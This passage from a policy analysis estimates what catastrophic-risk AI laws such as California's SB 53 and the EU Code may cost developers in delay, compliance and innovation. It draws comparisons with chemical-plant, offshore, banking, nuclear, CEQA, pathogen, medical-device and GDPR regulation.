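Opponents often point to products that reached Europe late or not at all. In the best-known cases, companies or regulators cited other laws:

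- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international release, because the Irish data protection regulator had raised privacy concerns.
- Apple brought the AI features it had withheld in 2024 over competition rules to European iPhones in spring 2025.
- Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025.
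- Meta also withheld a model that could handle images as well as text in July 2024, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that its concern was data protection law, not the AI Act.

None of these companies blamed its delay on a duty to assess catastrophic risk, and all four delays began before the AI Act imposed such a duty. The cases show that European regulation can delay AI products by months, but they provide little evidence about whether the Code does.

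Comparing American and European launch dates might not reveal future delays. CSET considers it unlikely that developers will build separate models for different jurisdictions. A company that needs another week to finish its European assessment could launch in the United States first, but it could also hold the model back everywhere. American customers would then wait because of a European rule, even though the two launch dates would match.

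According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who weren't US citizens from accessing two leading models, Mythos and Fable. The directive was the legal barrier to using these models in Europe that month, and it was far more restrictive than a requirement to publish an assessment.

### How much a short delay costs

Opponents can reasonably answer that even a short delay is expensive when a new model leads the market for only a few months. One way to test this is to assume that a successor replaces each model after 90 days. Another is to use the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated from recent models that this length was doubling about every 3.5 months. The estimate covers only coding tasks, where progress may be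 unusually fast.

| Delay | Share of a 90-day lead | Shortfall in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 2% |
| 7 days | 8% | 4% |
| 28 days | 31% | 17% |

The last column compares the delayed developer with where it would have been on the same date without the delay. After a 28-day delay, the longest tasks that customers could give its model would be about 17 per cent shorter. A developer could lose its lead in those four weeks, though a three-day delay would be hard to notice.

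The share of the lead lost is calculated as if only one model were late and its successor still arrived on time. If every model is late by the same number of days, each keeps its 90 days on the market. The main harms to the developer are then later income and the chance that a rival gets ahead. That chance is smaller if the rival has to do the same assessment, and greater if the rival is exempt or has enough staff to finish sooner.

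Delaying internal use would be more serious, because developers use each model to help build the next. If a new generation takes 90 days to build and work can't begin until the previous model has passed its assessment, seven extra days per generation slow progress by 7 per cent, and 28 extra days slow it by 24 per cent. Unlike a constant delay to public release, the lost time adds up with each generation.

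SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, but it sets no minimum waiting period. A developer can let its researchers use the model under restrictions while testers finish their work. Whether the law slows research therefore depends largely on how the developer writes its framework and on whether it needs the same people to run the assessments and build the next model.

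## What have comparable safety regimes cost?

Other dangerous industries have had to assess the risk of rare disasters for decades, and what they spent can help check the estimates for AI. In the closest cases, the assessment usually cost most firms less than 1 per cent of revenue. The large costs came from rebuilding equipment, from regulators changing the requirements during construction, and from lawsuits. However, most of the published figures are forecasts, and such forecasts are often wrong.

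### What makes a regime comparable

A safety regime is a good comparison for the AI laws if it has four features, all of which SB 53 has. It addresses a harm that is rare but very large, so firms can't learn much from past accidents. It makes operators assess the danger themselves, covers few firms, and requires disclosure rather than approval.

| Regime | Rare, very large harm | Operator must assess it | Few covered firms | Disclosure or approval |
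|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Yes | Yes | No, over 11,000 sites | Disclosure |
| British offshore platforms | Yes | Yes | Partly, dozens of operators | Approval |
| Large US banks | Yes, but financial | Yes | Yes, a few dozen at most | Mixed |
| US nuclear licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| California environmental review (CEQA) | Usually not | Partly, a public agency is responsible | No, thousands of projects a year | Attached to public permits |

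Nuclear licensing has three of the four features, as many as the chemical rules. It differs from the AI laws on the feature that matters most for cost, because a nuclear company that disagrees with its regulator can't start building.

### Chemical plants

Congress passed the law behind the US Risk Management Program in 1990, six years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,700 people. A site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must analyse its worst possible release, review its past accidents and run a prevention programme. It must also send a plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years. Sites that pose little danger to their neighbours have much lighter duties.

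GAO's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) reports that EPA expected the original rules to cost $144 million in the first year, $92 million in the second, and about $75 million a year in the long run. EPA expected first-year costs for most small manufacturers to be much less than 1 per cent of sales, and expected other small businesses to pay less than $1,000 to start complying.

EPA made the rules cheaper to comply with as it drafted them. Its 1993 proposal would have made large, complex sites write documents of 1,000 pages or more. EPA first thought the burden would be minimal for about 90 per cent of small businesses, but by 1995 it had concluded that the proposal would hurt them severely. It then introduced the tiers and limited the plans to items that companies could enter as data.

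A later paperwork notice in the Federal Register estimates the programme's reporting burden at 667,639 hours and $52.6 million a year for 14,513 respondents. That averages about $3,600 and 46 hours per respondent, far below the 333 hours per company that critics derived from the Commerce Department's AI proposal.

Costs rose when EPA required companies to do more than assess and report. EPA (2024) estimated that a set of additional requirements would cost $256.9 million a year across 11,740 facilities, or about $21,900 each. The most expensive part would require refineries and chemical manufacturers to look for safer ways to run their most hazardous processes. It would then require a higher-risk group to study whether the safest designs were practicable and to install at least one practicable safeguard.

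The search for safer methods would cost $18.5 million a year, and the practicability studies $27 million. Installing the safeguards would cost $168.7 million, almost four times as much as the two assessments combined. Outside audits, mainly for sites that had an accident, would add $7.5 million.

Costs also vary widely between firms, which the average doesn't show. EPA expected the 2024 rule to cost less than 1 per cent of revenue for about 91 per cent of the affected small firms, between 1 and 3 per cent for 6.3 per cent of them, and more than 3 per cent for 2.8 per cent.

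In February 2026, EPA proposed to undo most of these changes. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) puts the net saving at $235 million to $240 million a year, more than 90 per cent of the 2024 estimate. The proposal would limit the safer-technology analysis to new processes and drop the requirement to implement the results. It would either abolish the outside audits or keep them for ten years at sites with at least two accidents in five years.

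The 2024 notice probably overstated the cost of the safeguards by about $38 million a year. Using a 7 per cent discount rate, which gives less weight to later costs, it put the cost at $204.9 million a year. The 2026 notice starts from the same ten-year costs and gets $167 million. The earlier figure matches what EPA would get if it mistakenly used the total discounted at 3 per cent when spreading the costs over the ten years.

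Apart from that correction, the two administrations use nearly the same cost estimates, but they disagree about whether the spending prevents accidents. Neither has measured what companies paid, because most of the 2024 requirements don't apply until May 2027. EPA asked companies whether they had spent anything yet.

The evidence that the rules reduce accidents is mixed. Reportable accidents at registered sites fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and the rate per site fell by about 41 per cent. The original rules applied throughout, but better equipment or ordinary business reasons could also explain the decline. EPA found in 2019 that places with their own safer-technology rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. The evidence from New Jersey's programme was inconclusive because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year.

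The official count also leaves out some serious accidents. It omits a June 2019 fire and explosions at a Philadelphia refinery because the refinery removed the damaged process from the programme before its next report was due. Gross (2026) reports in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* that releases that hurt or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. This category is narrower than EPA's, so EPA's total could fall while these releases increased.

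The California Attorney General (2026) and other state and local officials objected in May that EPA had not justified the reversal. OMB, the White House budget office, listed the rule in its regulatory agenda as still only proposed. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted in August that EPA would finalize the rule by the end of the year. EPA had already added similar requirements in 2017 and withdrawn most of them in 2019. Repeated changes also cost companies money, and EPA expects them to spend $13.4 million just reading the new rule.

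### British offshore platforms

In July 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for every installation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the operator convincingly argues otherwise.

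Britain adopted the recommendation in 1992 regulations. Operators had to submit safety cases for existing platforms by November 1993, and could not run a platform after November 1995 unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case. According to the trade association Oil & Gas UK's *Piper Alpha: Lessons Learnt* (2008), the regulator had accepted a case for every installation by then. An approval regime can therefore start without stopping an industry if companies may keep operating while the regulator reviews the first applications.

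The same document puts the industry's spending on safety after the disaster at about £1 billion. British oil and gas sales were very roughly £10 billion a year at the time, so this was about a tenth of one year's sales, or 1 per cent a year spread over a decade. But much of the money went on equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which companies bought in response to the disaster, before Cullen reported. The £1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the 1992 regulations added, and a reliable figure for the cost of writing the safety cases is much harder to find.

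Evidence that safety cases work is also limited. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters were already rare, and the industry changed its equipment and management at the same time. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but critics say they can create false confidence because good ones are difficult to write and review.

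An offshore operator can spread the cost of a safety case over the decades that a platform operates. Since 2005 it has had to review the case thoroughly only every five years, unless something important changes. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have to spread the same work over a much shorter period. It could reuse some of its arguments but would need new evidence whenever a model became more capable.

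### Large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave American banks with at least $50 billion in assets two duties that resemble a catastrophic-risk assessment. In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses in an imagined severe recession, and the Federal Reserve makes its own estimate. In a resolution plan, or "living will", the bank explains how it could go bankrupt without bringing down other institutions.

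Planning rules for large banks fall between disclosure and approval. A bank can keep lending while regulators read its plan, but for several years the Federal Reserve could stop it from raising dividends if its planning was poor. In April 2016, regulators rejected the living wills of five of the largest banks. They rejected Wells Fargo's again that December and temporarily barred the bank from setting up new international units.

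Few banks have disclosed what these exercises cost, but Citigroup is an exception. After the Federal Reserve rejected its capital plan in March 2014, the bank said it would spend about $180 million on the stress-test process in the second half of that year, roughly 0.5 per cent of its revenue for those six months. A well-prepared bank would probably pay less, because Citigroup was repairing a failed process. Its six-month figure is twice the $90 million assumed earlier for a year of thorough testing by a large AI developer.

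The living wills also became very long. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told senators in 2014 that some ran to tens of thousands of pages. Regulators kept asking for more detail after reading the first plans, which no one could have predicted from the original legal text. AI developers' reports could grow in the same way, particularly in Europe, where the AI Office can ask for more information.

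Smaller banks had complained that the law made them build much the same planning departments as Wall Street firms. Congress reduced the burden in 2018 by raising the main threshold to $250 billion in assets, which shows that legislators can correct a threshold they have set too low. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. It tested 35 banks in 2018 and 18 in 2019.

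Raising a threshold also exempts firms that may later fail. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Under the revised rules, its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have saved it, because high interest rates caused the bank's problems and the Federal Reserve generally tested banks in those years against recessions with low rates.

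### Nuclear licensing

People who worry that AI rules will grow often have nuclear power in mind. US law requires companies to get a licence before building or operating a reactor. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, modelled on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. Developers would need permission before training a very large model and would have to pass agreed tests before releasing it. The paper lists keeping regulatory overhead low as one of the proposal's five main challenges.

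NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour applying for approval of its reactor design. The labour is about 6,000 times the 333 hours estimated for the Commerce Department's AI rule. But some of that work was engineering NuScale would have needed anyway, and the company can use the certified design for many reactors.

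The much larger question is how far regulation raised the cost of building the plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the real cost of an American plant. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and a critic of the industry, calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that construction costs had risen 142 per cent in real terms during the 1970s. He also attributed much of the rise to safety requirements, but considered them a reasonable response to problems that appeared as more plants opened.

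Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) reached a lower figure in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They linked safety requirements to about a third of the increase between 1976 and 2017 in the direct cost of the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor. For whole plants, they found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. They also found that workers became less productive.

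These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because one covers an entire plant and another covers only the direct cost of a single component. They also treat indirect costs differently. Suppose a regulator orders thicker pipe supports after workers have installed the old ones. The new steel is clearly a cost of regulation. But the crew also has to wait for revised drawings, and the company pays supervisors and interest for longer. An analyst could attribute the costs of that delay to regulation or to poor project management.

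Delay is especially expensive for a nuclear plant because the owner borrows billions of dollars before selling any electricity. A company that borrows $6 billion at 8 per cent pays $480 million in interest for each year that a finished plant stands idle. An AI developer waiting to release a model also loses income, but it can use its chips to run an older model for customers or train the next one.

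Experience abroad suggests that costs need not rise under regulation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found very different cost trends. Costs in South Korea fell as the country repeatedly built similar designs. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so stable designs and requirements probably mattered more than whether approval was required.

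### Is SB 53 another CEQA?

CEQA, the environmental law that OpenAI warned California not to repeat for AI, makes public agencies study a project's effects before they approve it. The studies are usually a small expense. BAE Urban Economics, in *CEQA in the 21st Century* (2016), found that they made up 0.025 to about 0.5 per cent of total development costs in its case studies. The Rose Foundation, an environmental group that defends the law, commissioned the work. The figures leave out delay and litigation, which most critics complain about.

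The comparison with SB 53 depends largely on who can sue. Under CEQA, neighbours, trade unions, environmental groups and business rivals can challenge a project in court, and some do so for reasons that have little to do with the environment. Albergotti notes that taxpayers often pay for the resulting lawsuits. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but a rival can't sue under the act on the grounds that a developer's risk assessment was too short.

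A judge in a CEQA lawsuit can halt construction, or cancel the project's approval and make the agency redo its study. Filing a suit does not automatically stop construction, but it may still cause a long delay because lenders often refuse to finance a project until the case is over. SB 53 requires no approval that a court could cancel, and the usual consequence of a bad report is a fine.

CEQA also covers far more activity than SB 53, whose full duties fall on five to seven companies. BAE Urban Economics counted an average of 195 CEQA lawsuits a year, or 0.7 for every 100 projects, which implies about 28,000 projects a year. Critics of CEQA found a similar rate of lawsuits. Hernandez and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight, in *In the Name of the Environment* (2015), counted more than 600 in three years.

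The low rate of litigation may understate CEQA's burden. A builder who fears a lawsuit may commission a longer study, agree to a union's demands or abandon the project, and a count of lawsuits includes none of these. California's legislature decided the burden on housing was too great and exempted many urban housing projects in 2025. But this deterrent effect depends partly on how many people can sue and what a court can do to the project.

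OpenAI's comparison therefore misdescribes SB 53, though it is a useful warning about how a law can change. When CEQA passed in 1970, many people thought it applied only to public works. Two years later, in *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, the state supreme court extended it to private projects that needed a public permit. SB 53 could become more like CEQA if the legislature let private parties challenge assessments and let courts block releases. Plaintiffs might also try California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices that cost them money, though it is uncertain whether courts would accept such a case.

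### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Many of these figures are predictions, so any tendency by regulators to guess too high or too low matters. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later evidence for 28 rules, mostly American ones about the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, it was roughly right or the evidence was unclear.

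Much of the error came from misjudging how much activity a rule would affect. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. If only 600 factories comply, the total is $6 million, even though the agency got the cost per factory right. The rule then costs less partly because it achieves less. For the environmental and workplace rules, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of cost per unit were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high.

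Forecasters consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Companies found cheaper methods that forecasters had not foreseen. Forecasters also struggle to work out what firms would have done without a rule, and it is equally hard to work out how much testing AI developers would do voluntarily.

EPA's forecast for the chemical programme was too high in total but too low per site. In 1996 EPA said the programme would affect 12,500 small entities, 19 per cent of the total, which implies about 66,000 altogether. Congress exempted many fuel sellers in 1999, and by 2024 the programme covered 11,740 sites. Divided among the original 66,000, the long-run forecast of $75 million a year works out at about $1,100 per site, or roughly $2,100 in 2022 prices. The later estimate for paperwork alone is about $3,600 per respondent. Part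 of the increase is probably because the simplest sites left the programme.

Later reviews make the pattern look weaker. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House budget office examined 47 federal rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate benefits even more than costs. The economist David Simpson, in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2014), argued that the available studies were too few and too unrepresentative to establish a general bias. Researchers can only check rules for which someone has collected later data, and those rules may not be typical.

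The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seriously underestimated the cost of a duty much like the one in the AI laws. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to assess their own financial controls and publish the result. Most large ones must also hire an auditor to check the assessment. In 2003, the SEC predicted that companies' part of the work would cost them an average of $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, about 48 times as much.

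The comparison is partly unfair to the SEC, because its estimate left out the auditor's fee and the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion. But the SEC also failed to foresee how much evidence auditors would demand under a new, cautious standard. Regulators replaced that standard in 2007. In a later SEC survey, the average cost for companies with an outside audit fell from $2.87 million before the reform to $2.33 million after it.

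Illinois could repeat this experience when its yearly audits of AI developers begin in 2028. There is no settled standard for such audits, and an auditor who fears blame for a disaster has good reason to ask for more documents. But the paperwork would still be a small expense for the biggest developers if its cost were underestimated by as much as the SEC's was. Multiplying the earlier high estimate of $450,300 by 48 to match the SEC's error gives $21.6 million, or 0.24 per cent of $9 billion in research computing. The same amount would take more than a fifth of a $100 million research budget.

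### Cost as a share of revenue or project cost

| Regime | Cost | Share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 1996 rules | First year, most small manufacturers | Well under 1% of sales | Regulator's forecast |
| Chemical plants, 2024 additions | Small firms, including safeguards | Under 1% of revenue for 91%; over 3% for 2.8% | Regulator's forecast |
| Offshore platforms | About £1 billion, mostly before the 1992 regulations | Roughly 10% of one year's sales | Industry estimate |
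| Bank stress tests | Citigroup, $180 million in six months | About 0.5% of revenue | Company statement |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | $4.36 million in the first year | About 0.09% of revenue | Industry survey |
| Nuclear plants | All effects of regulation on construction | As much as 75% of plant cost; other studies imply much less | Disputed studies |
| CEQA | The environmental study only | 0.025% to about 0.5% of project cost | Case studies |

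These percentages don't transfer directly to AI developers, whose research budgets can exceed their revenue, but the relative costs are more useful. Chemical companies spent much less on studying dangers than on installing equipment to reduce them, and an environmental study costs a builder much less than a year in court. An AI law that requires only assessment and publication should therefore cost developers far less than one that also requires particular safeguards or an official's approval.

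The experience of small firms under these regimes is also relevant to AI. EPA and Congress both found that duties designed for large organisations could be too heavy for smaller ones, and responded with lighter tiers or a higher threshold. SB 53 distinguished between large and smaller developers from the start. The EU's rules have no revenue test, so the small minority of chemical firms that were badly affected is a more relevant precedent there.

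Physical industries are a poor guide to the cost of testing AI. Engineers know how chlorine spreads and what pressure a pipe can take, and they can apply the same methods for years. AI tests go out of date much faster, which could make testing more expensive than an estimate based on the chemical figures, even when the documents remain cheap to produce. But an AI developer can run many tests automatically and change a model's safeguards without shutting down a factory.

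## Have comparable rules reduced innovation or competition in other industries?

Besides adding compliance spending, a rule can keep new firms out of a market or lead researchers to drop projects, and these losses don't appear in anyone's accounts. Studies of other industries have found signs of both. The effects were largest where people needed permission to do the work or sell the product, and where a rule covered small firms as fully as large ones. SB 53 requires no permission and exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so this evidence is more relevant to the harm AI laws could do if they became stricter than to the harm they do now.

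Such studies have difficulty estimating what would have happened without the rule. The better studies compare a group the rule covered with a similar group it didn't, before and after the rule took effect. If output falls by 10 per cent in the covered group and by 4 per cent in the other, the researchers attribute the extra 6 percentage points to the rule. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

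### Dangerous pathogens

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Congress responded with two laws that restricted research on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register before working with anything on the list, guard the material and accept inspections, and everyone with access must pass a federal security check. These rules are the closest existing parallel to catastrophic-risk rules for AI, because they apply to research and aim to prevent rare events that could kill many people.

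Dias and colleagues (2010) tested whether the laws had held back research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They divided the number of research papers on each by the funding for that research, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws don't cover. The table shows their results, as Morse (2015) reports them in *Pathogen Security*, and the cost per paper implied by those results.

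| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Implied cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000, rising to $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000, rising to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | $38,000, rising to $59,000 |

Research on the bacterium the laws didn't cover also produced 35 per cent fewer papers per dollar, so something besides the laws was making research more expensive. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars after 2002 instead of three, and Ebola research nine instead of six. Papers per dollar were therefore about 73 per cent lower for anthrax and 34 per cent lower for Ebola than the general trend would predict.

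The laws may be responsible for only part of that loss. Funding for these pathogens rose after the attacks, and new programmes have to equip laboratories and train people before they publish much. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. He also notes that universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants, but this would probably have affected *Klebsiella* research too. The study used only one comparison organism, which is weak support for a precise estimate.

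Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules slowed them down. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. A virologist at an army laboratory said she had waited about a month for access to the most secure area in 1998, while new staff later waited six to nine months just to start training. The army has stricter rules of its own, so the civilian laws can't explain all of that delay.

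The field still grew after 2002, with more papers on both pathogens each year and more institutions taking part. New researchers also joined, but many soon left. The study therefore supports critics who say that catastrophic-risk rules make research less productive, but not those who expect such rules to concentrate it in a few large laboratories with security departments.

Some of the burden came from treating every listed organism alike. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the government expected the 2002 rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. By the end of 2012, only a little over 400 facilities had registered. Some prominent scientists had publicly given up this research, but the forecast may simply have been too high. In 2010 the president ordered a separate tier for the most dangerous agents,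 and officials put 13 in it. They could then add security for those agents without applying it to the whole list.

In December 2008 a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered burns that killed her 18 days later. The university system responded with more inspections, more training and stricter procedures for dangerous chemicals, but nobody needed a federal security check. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) followed 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017 and compared those that handled chemicals with those that did only theory or computing.

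Publications in the experimental laboratories fell by about 3 per cent relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The few laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily cut back on flammable and unfamiliar ones, but their general research agenda didn't appear to change. The result doesn't rule out a modest loss of output. It also reflects both the new rules and the first criminal case against an American professor over laboratory safety, which resulted from the accident and gave other professors a reason to be careful.

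### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk devices, in Class III, generally have to support their applications with clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. In an industry survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

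In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in approval than the next one. She estimated that such a delay adds up to at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. An earlier version of the study, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, estimated the loss at about 8 per cent of a product's expected lifetime revenue.

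Uncertainty about the procedure contributed more to the delay than the newness of the technology, which had little effect. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent once the FDA had published what an application should contain, since the first company in a category had in effect been waiting while the regulator learned what to ask.

Small companies seem to avoid being the first to introduce a new kind of device. Private companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the truly new ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. The approval process may have discouraged them, but they may also have less money for the research such devices require. Stern's data cover only devices that reached the FDA, so they can't show how many products companies never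 tried to develop.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of approval. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less strictly regulated class, often after long and unpredictable delays. Rogers compared 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, with similar types that were not reclassified.

| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
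|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140%, more with some comparison groups | Up 62%, but not statistically clear in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

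The 600 per cent increase was from a low base. Before the change, an average device type attracted 0.1 new firms a year, so the number rose from about one a decade to seven. But submissions from the least experienced companies rose by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for companies that had spent the most time dealing with the FDA. Knowing the process well is an advantage that companies lose when the process gets easier.

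These results are the best evidence that heavy approval requirements suppress innovation and entry, but they don't show that every duty to assess risk does so. The biggest gains came from making approval less burdensome rather than abolishing it, since Class II devices still need FDA clearance. The move to Class I, where registration replaced approval, had a smaller effect on patents, possibly because Class II devices already faced a lighter process or because products such as ventilator tubing offer less room for invention.

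Safety probably improved after the move to Class I because manufacturers lost the partial protection against lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them. It improved most at large companies, which can't escape a big claim by going bankrupt. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after that legal protection had already ended, Rogers found no improvement.

The study's main weakness as a guide to AI is that the FDA chose to reclassify established devices whose dangers it understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II improved safety only once the type was about 30 years old. Developers replace frontier AI models within months, and nobody yet has a comparable record of how they fail. The study is therefore more useful for estimating what an approval regime would cost AI developers than for deciding whether they could safely do without one.

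### Data protection

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how organisations may collect, use and share personal data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It applies to firms of almost every size, inside or outside the EU, if they handle EU residents' data. A two-person app company has much the same basic duties as Google. The economist Jiménez Hernández estimates that the regulation affects more than 20 million firms.

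The GDPR made the market for website vendors more concentrated, at least for a while. These outside companies sell advertising, host videos and count visitors for websites. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites and found that vendor use fell by 15 per cent for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

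Websites preferred large vendors even though the GDPR did not require them to. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites expected these vendors to offer better products or lower legal risk. A rule can therefore favour big companies through their customers' choices, even if small companies can afford to comply.

The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising vendors were still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. That decline doesn't prove the law's effect was temporary. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old vendors because nobody was enforcing the rules. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and there was no clean comparison group to separate that growth from the law's effect. The first-week estimate is more reliable because other trends had little time to affect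 it.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration. Even websites that didn't have to comply because they served audiences outside the EU reduced their connections to vendors. This makes the finding of a broad reaction more credible, but makes an unaffected comparison group even harder to find.

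*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million phone apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. Launches of apps that would have become popular fell nearly as sharply as the rest, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The researchers' economic model implied that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run.

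The chief weakness is the lack of a comparison group, and a response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. On a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, much as it had before.

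This objection badly weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but it links at least some of the losses directly to the law.

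The GDPR also changed how established firms use data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. European customers reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent, relative to comparable American firms. The researchers calculated that a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data would have produced the same response.

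ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports that that increase raised the cost of producing information by only 4 per cent, because data is just one of the things firms need to produce it. The study covers customers of one cloud provider and measures their data use, not new products. Some of its American firms probably served Europeans and had to comply too, which would make the true effect larger. Some of the drop in data use was intended, because the GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data they don't need.

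### Size thresholds and bunching

Exempting small firms makes a rule much narrower than the GDPR, but it gives firms just below the size limit a reason to stay small. Suppose a rule costs €35,000 a year and applies to firms with at least 50 employees, and each employee adds €10,000 to yearly profit. A firm with 49 employees earns €490,000. If it hires one more, it earns €500,000 minus €35,000, or €465,000. Its profit doesn't exceed €490,000 again until it has 53 employees, when it earns €495,000.

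Now suppose that, without the rule, there would be 100 firms at each size from 45 to 55 employees. With the rule, firms that would have had 50, 51 or 52 employees stop at 49. There are then 400 firms with 49 employees, none with 50 to 52, and still 100 at every other size. Economists call this pile-up bunching, and they can use it to infer what the rule costs. Firms give up the profit from three extra employees to avoid the rule, but not the profit from four, so the rule must cost them between €30,000 and €40,000 a year.

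In France, during the period economists have studied most, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), linked administrative records on French firms to their patents. The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their exports rose, firms just below it also increased their patenting less than other firms did. A new product is worth less to a firm if the growth it brings will trigger new duties.

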